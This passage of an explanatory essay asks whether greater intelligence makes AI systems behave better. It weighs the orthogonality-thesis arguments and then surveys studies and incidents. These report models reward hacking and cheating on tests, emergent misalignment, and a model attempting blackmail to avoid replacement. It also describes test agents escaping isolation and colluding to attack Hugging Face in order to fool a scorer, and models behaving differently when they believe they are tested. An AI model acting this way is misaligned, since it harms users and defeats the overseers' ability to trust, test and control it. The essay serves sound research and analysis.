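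The confusion matters because it makes a bad argument look good. The argument is that a superintelligence would almost certainly be deadly if intelligence and goals were unrelated, because only a small fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival. This follows only if developers pick goals at random. As Thorstad argued about the power-seeking theorem, counting possible sets of values doesn't show how probable each one is. *a tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* adds that nearly all developers strongly prefer not to wipe out the world, which could outweigh a lot of technical difficulty. The paper also suggests that a machine might be unable to understand social life without acquiring a genuine sense of social responsibility. That seems too hopeful, since successful con artists understand social life very well.

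The claim about training needs its own evidence. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) says that training a system to be very good at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. This is true, but training may still have a good chance of success without a guarantee. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, offers tentative reasons to expect the thesis to hold for a superintelligence built by methods close to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Reinforcement learning is flexible. The same algorithm could learn to win or lose at chess, depending on which result developers reward. It might therefore produce good goals as easily as bad ones, if developers knew how to reward the right thing.

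### Could a machine think better of its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to how people use it. (Vincent Müller is a philosopher, not the Müller of the AlgorithmWatch paper.) They reduce the case for existential risk to two claims. The first is that superintelligence is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each claim is true in some sense, but that "intelligence" means something different in each.

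A machine would need *general* intelligence, like human intelligence but greater, to get out of control. People with general intelligence can ask whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that the agent never questions. An argument that combines the claim about losing control with the orthogonality thesis is invalid because it changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway. It makes the same mistake as arguing that no feathers are dark because feathers are light and nothing light is dark.

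Müller and Cannon give the example of a vastly improved Go program. In the usual story, it works out that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet it never works out that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this limit on its reasoning arbitrary. Existing Go programs are harmless because they can't think about anything beyond the board. A program that could think about power supplies and human psychology should also be able to think about its own goal, as people often do. An adult playing chess with a child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

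Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that a machine could examine its goal at length and still keep it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it compares the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. Dung makes the same point about a football player who wants his team to win. If he came to want the other team to win, he might join it, which would work against his current goal.

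As for the Go program, Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it wouldn't conclude that it is. If "better" just means "leads to more wins at Go", then keeping a promise is not better than breaking it, other things being equal, and the program makes no mistake in saying so. It could even agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments and still consider that irrelevant to Go.

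But Häggström takes seriously the possibility that "better" has an objective meaning, in which case the program would be wrong. For an objective morality to save us, moral truths would have to exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent would have to be able to learn them, and knowing them would have to compel the agent to follow them. These conditions amount to the first three premises of the argument for benevolence, and he calls their combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If they all held, the paperclip maximizer would give up paperclips. He concedes that his reply was slightly circular, because it assumed that a machine could have a stable goal like maximizing paperclips.

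He doubts that the Tall Order holds and adds that morality might still call for human extinction, as it does in the hedonium case. Müller and Cannon write that there are some arguments for thinking extinction "ethically the best solution", though they don't advocate it. The possibility that the Tall Order is true also only reduces the danger. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true, and gives it a one-in-four chance of being true. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 15%.

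Häggström is right on the main point, because being able to question a goal doesn't give a machine a reason to drop it. But his reply works best for a machine that has a single precise goal and knows it perfectly. He admits that people aren't like this, and says we change our minds because we don't clearly know our final goals. A machine that learned its goals from messy training might not know them clearly either, so it might change its mind as people do, for better or worse.

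Even if Müller and Cannon's argument succeeded, it would not show that AI is safe. They accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Learning what a goal means

A machine may have to think about its goal to find out what the goal is. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) points out that even "maximize paperclips" is hopelessly vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long that couldn't hold anything we would call paper, or clips that nobody is left to use. If paperclips have to be potentially useful to someone, the maximizer becomes much less threatening. Programmers couldn't settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn its final goal.

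This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls "Hume's dilemma". Learning requires a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. If a machine judges its final goal by some further standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no further standard, any change is arbitrary, and it hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that an agent can aim for coherence, a good fit among all its beliefs and aims, without treating any of them as fixed. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, readers think that he has learned something, not merely that his preferences have changed.

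A coherent agent also has to cooperate with its own future self. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a *future* Tuesday. Another philosopher, Sharon Street, described the life of such a person, whom she named Hortense. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows she will be horrified that day and try to cancel, so she might hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom thought that someone with this quirk could still be extremely intelligent. Petersen replies that Hortense works against herself, and that because her goals change twice a week, she breaks a rule Bostrom expects intelligent agents to follow.

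From there, Petersen argues that a superintelligence would see no sharp line between its own goals and those of other agents. If it has to respect what its future self will want, it should also respect what everyone else wants, which is more or less what ethics requires.

This last step is the weakest, because a machine's future self and other people can differ in important ways even if there is no sharp line between them. The future self will carry on the machine's plans and inherit its memories, while most other people will do neither. Petersen also mentions another philosopher's example of a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximize suffering. And a machine with a goal simple enough to program exactly, such as calculating the digits of pi, wouldn't have to learn its goal.

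Petersen, arguing as a devil's advocate, claimed only that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allows. His argument gives that claim some support, because today's most capable systems learn what people want from examples and feedback rather than from an exact formula.

### When it pays to change a goal

An agent can also have a selfish reason to change its goal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, show how this could happen in dealings with others. ("AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a precise statement of what an agent values.)

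Suppose Alice can help a machine make 100 extra paperclips, and the machine promises her a reward that would leave it with 30 fewer. Once she has helped, giving her the reward would only reduce the number of paperclips, so a pure paperclip maximizer would break its promise. Alice foresees this and doesn't help. But suppose the machine first rewrites its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 1,000 paperclips, and lets her inspect the change. She now helps, the machine keeps its promise, and it ends up with 70 more paperclips than if it had kept its old goal, so changing the goal was the right choice even by the old goal's standard.

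Miller and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality thesis is false if it means that any goal can be combined with any level of intelligence in every environment. They don't dispute a weaker version, in which each combination is possible in at least one environment.

Changing its values benefits a machine only if it cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of what it values. A machine far more powerful than everyone else has no need to win their trust, so the full thesis still applies to the case that worries people most. There is some hope if the change comes early. In the story that opens the paper, a weak machine starts to value human welfare so that its programmers won't turn it off, and it still does so once it is strong enough to kill them. But if the programmers couldn't inspect its goals, the machine would do better to only pretend to value human welfare.

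Miller and colleagues also imagine a world of many equally powerful machines competing so fiercely that each must give up almost all of its original goals to survive. A machine that began with kind goals could lose them too. Their counterexample shows that intelligence can affect what an agent values, but it pushes the agent toward whatever its rivals and partners reward, which is not necessarily moral.

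### Did people grow kinder as they learned more?

The philosophical arguments are about machines that nobody has built, but there is some historical evidence about people. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker argued that violence has declined over the centuries and that better reasoning is one of the causes. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimated that the yearly murder rate in western Europe fell from more than 20 per 100,000 people in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century. Governments also abolished slavery and stopped using torture as an ordinary part of trials. In Pinker's account, people who learn to think abstractly find it harder to treat their own interests as special, because they can't justify themselves to strangers just by saying that their pain matters because it is theirs.

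If this is right, a machine that knew more and reasoned better than any human might be gentler than any human. But Pinker also credits stronger governments and the growth of trade, and their effects are hard to separate from those of reasoning. The evidence is also weaker for war than for murder. Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb argued in 2016 that the largest wars are so rare that a few peaceful decades don't show that the danger has fallen. Education doesn't prevent atrocities. Eight of the fifteen men at the Wannsee conference, where Nazi officials coordinated the murder of Europe's Jews, held doctorates.

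Dung reports an argument by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and that most of the outstanding ones quickly left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left were Jewish, and the Nazis had driven them from their posts, so their departure is weak evidence that clever people have moral insight. Armstrong's examples of scientists who behaved badly include two Nazis, the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, but such lists of famous scientists are weaker evidence than studies of ordinary people.

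A more serious problem with applying this history to machines is that the people who learned more already had some sympathy. Humans evolved to love their children, resent cheats and care about their reputations. When campaigners against slavery described what happened on the ships, their readers already hated suffering but hadn't thought enough about whose suffering they were ignoring. This fits Hume's view, since the new facts redirected a feeling that people already had. A machine with no such feeling might learn the same facts and do nothing.

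History is much less encouraging about how more intelligent beings treat less intelligent ones. People know far more about animals' minds than they did two centuries ago, and some countries have passed laws against cruelty. Yet people now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, many after short lives in cages or crowded sheds. If a superintelligence treated us as we treat chickens, its knowledge of our suffering would do little to protect us.

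### Values learned along with language

Machines might acquire something like human sympathy from human writing. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues that this has already happened to some extent, and that the orthogonality thesis therefore doesn't apply to large language models. These models learn by predicting the next word in billions of texts, whose writers mostly tried to say things their readers would find acceptable. Given the words "Killing innocent people is", a model is far more likely to continue with "wrong" than with "OK". Heylighen sees zero chance that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory imaginable would propose human flesh as a raw material.

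Heylighen also argues that no intelligence could work well without values. Chess offers about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, which makes roughly 4 × 10^88 sequences, more than any computer could examine. The real world offers vastly more possibilities, so an intelligent agent needs a sense of what is relevant, which Heylighen thinks its values provide. A machine with one rigid goal would get stuck trying to think of everything that might interfere with it, from hurricanes to nesting birds.

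Chess is a poor example for his purposes. The program AlphaZero couldn't examine 10^88 sequences either, but it learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself, guided only by the rules and the results. It then beat one of the world's strongest chess programs. Its sense of relevance served one rigid goal, winning. This shows that an agent can know what is relevant without having anything like human values, though the same approach may not work everywhere, because the world is much messier than a chessboard.

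The argument about language models is better because it concerns what training produces. It suggests that the paperclip maximizer is a poor guide to systems that learn from human writing. But people also write propaganda, crime novels and instructions for fraud, and a model that predicts text well must be able to predict these too. Companies then train their models further, often by rewarding them for completing tasks. Heylighen accepts that a model trying to help its user might resort to something like blackmail, and wants developers to train models to refuse such methods. That extra training would hardly be necessary if models reliably acted on the values in their training texts.

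The cheating that METR detected in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that a machine can represent a moral rule accurately and still break it. The model had surely learned from its training texts that people disapprove of cheating on tests.

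## Do more capable models behave better?

A test can measure whether a model can recognize that an act is wrong, whether it says so when asked, or whether it refrains when the act would raise its score. The same model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. In 2025, METR found OpenAI's o3 tampering with the scoring of programming tasks. When METR asked o3 whether such behavior matched the user's intentions, it answered no all ten times.

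Only tests of what a model does directly address the hope that more intelligent models will be kinder. Tests of what a model knows or says are easier to run, because a researcher can ask questions and mark the answers.

### Are cleverer people kinder?

Psychologists have studied how intelligence relates to conduct as well as opinions. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Erik Gonzalez-Mulé, Michael Mount and In-Sue Oh pooled the results of earlier studies on intelligence and behavior at work. Across 43 samples, people with higher intelligence scores did somewhat more beyond their duties to help colleagues and employers. The correlation was 0.23, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. At that level, about 57% of people with above-average intelligence would also be above average in helpfulness, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For misconduct such as theft, the correlation across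 35 samples was −0.02, which is practically zero.

Clever people don't seem to be nastier than others. In 2013 Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues pooled 48 samples and found no consistent link between intelligence and narcissism, psychopathy or manipulativeness.

Intelligence matters more in games where both players can gain by cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Garett Jones (2008) compared experiments at many universities in which students played the game repeatedly. Students cooperated 5 to 8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score, though universities also differ in other ways. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) split players into two groups by intelligence test score. Both groups cooperated about equally at first,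 but the high scorers cooperated much more as they kept playing. The effect was strong where betrayal brought a quick gain and a later loss, so the high scorers may just have been better at seeing the later loss.

That explanation fits less well with a study of honesty by Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol (2017). They had 427 Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the result, and each point reported earned half an hour of early leave. Soldiers with higher army entrance scores were more honest on average, although nobody could have caught them lying.

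Knowing more about ethics seems to improve behavior less than one might hope. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) surveyed ethics professors, other philosophers and professors in other subjects. About 60% of the ethicists considered it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, compared with 19% of the professors outside philosophy. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, not far below the 45% of professors outside philosophy who had. The ethicists did not clearly behave better on any of the eight issues in the survey.

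These results transfer poorly to machines. Like the history of declining violence, they can suggest what slightly more intelligence adds to ordinary human feelings, but not what intelligence does without those feelings. They also cover a narrow range, since the gap between an average student and a brilliant one is tiny compared with the gap between people and a superintelligence. And cooperation in a repeated game benefits the players because they will meet again, which would hardly matter to a machine that no longer needed its partners.

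### Good advice and good conduct

Models have become very good at saying the right thing. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. These ratings measure how good the advice seemed to readers, and a deceptive adviser might also be rated highly.

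*MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, looked at the reasoning behind such answers, though not at how models behave. The researchers graded models on 1,000 moral scenarios using more than 23,000 criteria, such as whether the model had noticed a particular consideration. Models' scores on mathematics, coding and science tests did not predict how well they reasoned about the scenarios.

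To test conduct, researchers have to give a model something to gain by misbehaving. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which the nonprofit Palisade Research told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. The o3 model hacked the game in 88% of its runs, while the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. More capable models may cheat more in such a test simply because they are better at finding ways to cheat. *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheated less when they had a workable honest alternative.

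### How bad examples spread

The clearest evidence that a model's conduct can change while its ability stays largely the same is an experiment in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight such questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, including some in favor of AI enslaving humans. The original GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to these questions.

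The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with requests in which users said they needed it for a computer security class. This model did not become generally harmful, so the insecure code was not enough to cause the problem. The original model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which the assistant harmed an unsuspecting user. In an extended version that Betley's team published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate of harmful answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model.

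In 2025 Edward Turner and colleagues found the same effect in much weaker models, including one with only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), after training them on bad medical advice. A team at OpenAI found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. GPT-4o became harmful without becoming stupid, and it would not have needed more intelligence to recover. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence guarantees good conduct, at least at these models' level of intelligence.

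Betley's team chose the bad examples deliberately, so their experiment leaves open whether ordinary training could have the same effect. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in November 2025. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where cheating was possible. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for AI safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so chat-like tests alone would have missed the problem.

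As a remedy, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%, presumably because it no longer learned to associate cheating with being bad. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Anthropic published further research in August showing that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misconduct.

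### Learning to please the grader

Christiano's fear that training teaches models to pursue high scores rather than to help people is hard to test, because both goals usually lead to the same behavior. For example, a model that writes a good essay pleases both its user and its grader. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two goals apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026).

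Researchers took versions of o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. For example, if a model believes its user wants short answers but its grader prefers long ones, and it writes a long answer, it is probably trying to please the grader. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones.

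Comparing versions from one training run avoids the problem that finished models may differ in data, methods and developer. In this run, more training moved the versions toward satisfying the grader. But the training that made o3 more capable also rewarded it for satisfying graders, so the result doesn't show that capability itself was the cause. Nor does it show how far safety training would have countered the trend, since the run included none.

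### Which models cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. The tracker's cheating test gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counts how often each one cheats to complete them. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting what it had done.

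The table compares the cheating rates with scores on a general ability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, as given in 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The rates ran from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. More capable models seem at first sight to behave better, because the newest and strongest are mostly near the top of the table and weaker ones near the bottom.

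| Model | Developer | Ability score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 | 0.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 | 8.0–19.5% (range for Gemini 4 models) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 | 1.1% |

Among these five models, the developer is a much better guide to cheating than the ability score. Sol has the lowest ability score but the second-lowest rate of cheating, while Carbon outscores two models that cheat less. Within a single company, ability makes little difference. Fable 5.2 is well ahead of Opus 5.5 in ability, yet they cheat equally often, and the gap between OpenAI's two models is too small to mean much. (The range of uncertainty for Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.)

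Newer models cheat less than some of their predecessors. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. But a new model usually comes with new training methods as well as more ability, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Grok 4.7, from Musk's company, cheated in 50.9% of runs, and four models that anyone can download cheated in 16.6 to 44.1%. These models also differ from OpenAI's in who trained them and how, so comparing them with OpenAI's can't isolate the effect of ability either.

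An earlier set of tests gave a similar result. In July the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, reported that every model it had checked for cheating tried to cheat in hacking exercises. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates for three successive OpenAI models, each tested in 475 runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, which shows no clear trend. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* concludes that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect how much a model cheats.

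AISI also compared what the models did with what they said afterwards. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes said it was allowed, perhaps through misunderstanding. But some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway.

Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. With no instruction about cheating, they cheated 33.0% of the time. When the instructions listed forbidden shortcuts and threatened automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%, though a warning increased cheating in four models. The cheating that remained despite a clear list of rules suggests that at least some of it wasn't due to ignorance of them.

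A low rate of cheating doesn't mean that a model is honest in other ways. Astra is the flagship of the company whose models cheat least on Gray Swan's tasks. Yet Artificial Analysis reported in November that Astra, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the factual questions it couldn't answer correctly, instead of admitting that it didn't know, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort. Different kinds of good behavior therefore don't all improve together as models become more intelligent, or even when they are trained well.

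Even a 0.8% cheating rate would matter in a deployed system. If the rate held in ordinary use, a million tasks would include 8,000 cases of cheating. Some would be trivial, but in others the model might delete files that somebody needed. These would be present harms, regardless of what they suggest about future systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026, which helped set off September's dispute, began as cheating on a test. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some had received impossible tasks by mistake. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the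 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI (2026) at first reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. Hjalmar Wijk is Cotra's colleague at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though the company could remove non-public information from their report.

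They found that the agents realized the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would be useful and were inclined to help their "peers". *The Hugging Face Incident*, an explainer based on METR's data, counts at least twenty agents that considered whether to join the attack or cheat in other ways, and three that considered warning people. METR found no evidence that any agent tried to warn anyone. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to join.

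This is a problem for the claim that anyone who understands a moral truth is moved to act on it. A defender could reply that the agents produced the word "unethical" without understanding it. That may be true, but the defender then needs a way to tell whether a machine understands that doesn't depend on whether it behaves well. Otherwise, no misconduct could count as evidence against the claim.

People who worry about losing control of AI saw the HuggingFace hack as confirming their fears. Mowshowitz's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) called the findings "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot and thought it might be the last. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports other cases in which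 the two companies' models hacked real organizations during safety tests. Researchers doubted that tighter security alone would prevent a repeat, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

Other people saw negligence by a company. Ward argues that at every step, the safeguard meant to stop such behavior was "something a person could switch off". OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses for released models to measure the agents' full hacking ability. It later wrote in a technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. Because OpenAI chose to test hacking tools without its usual safeguards, it has little excuse for their escape. Fifteen state attorneys general have ordered the company to preserve evidence, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

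The two readings are compatible, and OpenAI's statement supports both. If the guardrails would have caught the agents, the company was careless to do without them. But catching agents doesn't make them better behaved, and OpenAI did not claim that its agents wouldn't have tried. People who blame OpenAI therefore have a good case about what happened in July. For their argument to be as reassuring about later models, they would have to show that safeguards will keep up with agents that are better at evading them.

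How people interpret the incident also affects which laws they want. Two members of Congress cited it when they introduced a bill requiring large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill requires companies to report certain dangerous events only when they happen outside structured testing. A company might therefore not have to report another incident like this one, which should concern people on both sides.

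Bad conduct can also spread among agents that would behave well alone. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheating accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheating, 34% still cheated. The behavior carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen cheating accepted did it again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

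Vaid's results help explain how 700 agents could join an attack that one agent called malicious. They also mean a tracker that only covers agents working alone may underestimate how often agents would cheat in large groups, which is how companies increasingly use them.

### Conduct in tests and outside them

All of these rates come from experiments or tests, and a model may behave differently if it notices that it is in one. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it discovered that an executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. It tried to blackmail him in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. The gap is large enough to take seriously, though something else may have contributed to it, because the researchers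 did not assign these beliefs at random.

If a more capable model is better at recognizing tests, its cheating rate on them could fall even though its conduct outside tests stays the same. Gray Swan keeps its test material private, which stops models from learning the answers in advance but not from noticing that a scenario looks artificial. Companies could check for this by examining a sample of the work their agents do for real customers.

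Such checks would cover only machines that people can supervise and switch off. Today's models cheat mostly to pass a task, so a high rate of cheating doesn't show that a superintelligence would aim to harm anyone. A low rate gives little reassurance, because a machine hiding its aims until it could act on them, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would also behave well with real customers.

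## Comparing harms already counted with harms forecast

A company can check how its AI agents treat real customers, but it can only guess how a machine would act once nobody could stop it. Deciding which danger is larger therefore requires comparing counts of existing harms with forecasts of future ones. The counts miss many of the harms central to the present-harm view, while forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction have ranged from about one in a million to more than one in three.

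### What the incident counts contain

The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which is roughly like the accident databases used in aviation. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, of harm or near harm from a deployed system, and editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers had reached 1,828.

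The number of incidents recorded in the database rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by the security firm RockCyber. In *Time*, Booth (2026) reported a steady rise in harms such as deepfake scams and chatbot-induced delusions.

But the totals depend partly on where the editors look, so they seem a poor measure of harm. The editors added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, compared with the 108 that Atherton (2026) reported for the three months to January. By my count of the titles, 15 of the 148 concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people.

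In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election prompted a search for older cases there. Atherton warns against using such clusters of cases to measure how often harm occurs.

A count of incidents can also give equal weight to very different amounts of harm. Incident 1492 is the missile strike on the school in Minab, which killed 157 people. In incident 1503, a name-reading system reportedly skipped some graduates and announced others wrongly at an Arizona college's ceremony.

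The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has a much larger collection because software compiles it. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service gathers more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events, about 1,000 of which involve AI. Language models then pick out the *incidents*, in which AI led to harm, and the *hazards*, in which it plausibly could. The total was about 17,048 in mid-September 2026, according to the OECD, and about 19,565 by 2 December, an increase of roughly 33 a day.

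Quoting that total as a count of harms would be a mistake, because it includes warnings about harms that may never happen. On 2 December, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed a warning from Musk about human extinction as a hazard. Six of the first nine entries for that day were hazards, including a talk in which the Greek prime minister warned students about deepfakes. People who cite the total as evidence for the present-harm view are therefore including some predictions made by the other side.

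### Harms that never reach the news

Both collections depend heavily on the press, and OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges that many incidents never become public. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 1% of a million benefit claims. Each of those 10,000 people gets a letter that says she doesn't qualify but doesn't mention the program, and she may assume the decision is correct. The database might gain one incident, but only if a reporter finds enough of these people and obtains the agency's records. A fake video of a film star, by contrast, is public from the start.

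The 148 incidents from May to July fit this pattern. Atherton put 27 under scams and impersonation and 25 under political influence, but only eight under public-sector power and automated institutional decisions. Another five concerned jobs, prices and profiling. The kinds of harm that Bender and Hanna emphasize made up less than a tenth of the incidents, though that share is weak evidence of how common those harms are.

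Press attention shifts too. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a 2026 OECD working paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that some receive a shrinking share of coverage. A harm can get less coverage because it has become rarer or because editors have lost interest in it.

Researchers can find unreported harms by examining an institution's own records. Obermeyer and his colleagues discovered the bias in the health algorithm this way. Patients could not have reported it because they could not see the scores. Records would also show the total number of decisions, which the incident counts lack. Aviation authorities know how many flights take off, so they can calculate accidents per flight. Nobody knows how many decisions AI systems make, so the rise from 233 incidents to 362 could reflect worse systems, wider use or more diligent reporting.

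### What experts expect

The best-known forecast of catastrophe, now mainly of historical interest, comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. It asked 1,321 of them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of about 50% for a similar question that organizers put to the audience at a Harvard event. That median is probably so high in large part because worried people are more likely to attend such events.

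The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has since set up a standing panel. It includes computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and think-tank staff. The panel also has *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record at predicting world events, and members of the public. One round in 2025 had 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). (LEAP is the panel's acronym.)

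In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely it is that, by 2100, AI will directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a median estimate of 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work. In the second case, the median estimate for a catastrophe of that size from any cause was 15%.

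The table compares these answers with older ones, including some from a 2022 tournament that the institute also ran.

| Who answered | What would happen | By when | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.38% |
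| Panel experts, 2026, slow progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, rapid progress | More than 10% of people die | 2100 | 10% |

A median does not show how widely forecasters disagree. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, even after leaving out seven people who answered zero. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

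Estimates also depend on how researchers word the question. Members of the public gave a median estimate of 5% for existential risk under one wording and 1 in 15 million under another, which asked for odds instead of a percentage and offered different examples for comparison. Experts' answers presumably vary less with wording, but experts have no experience of human extinction to draw on either.

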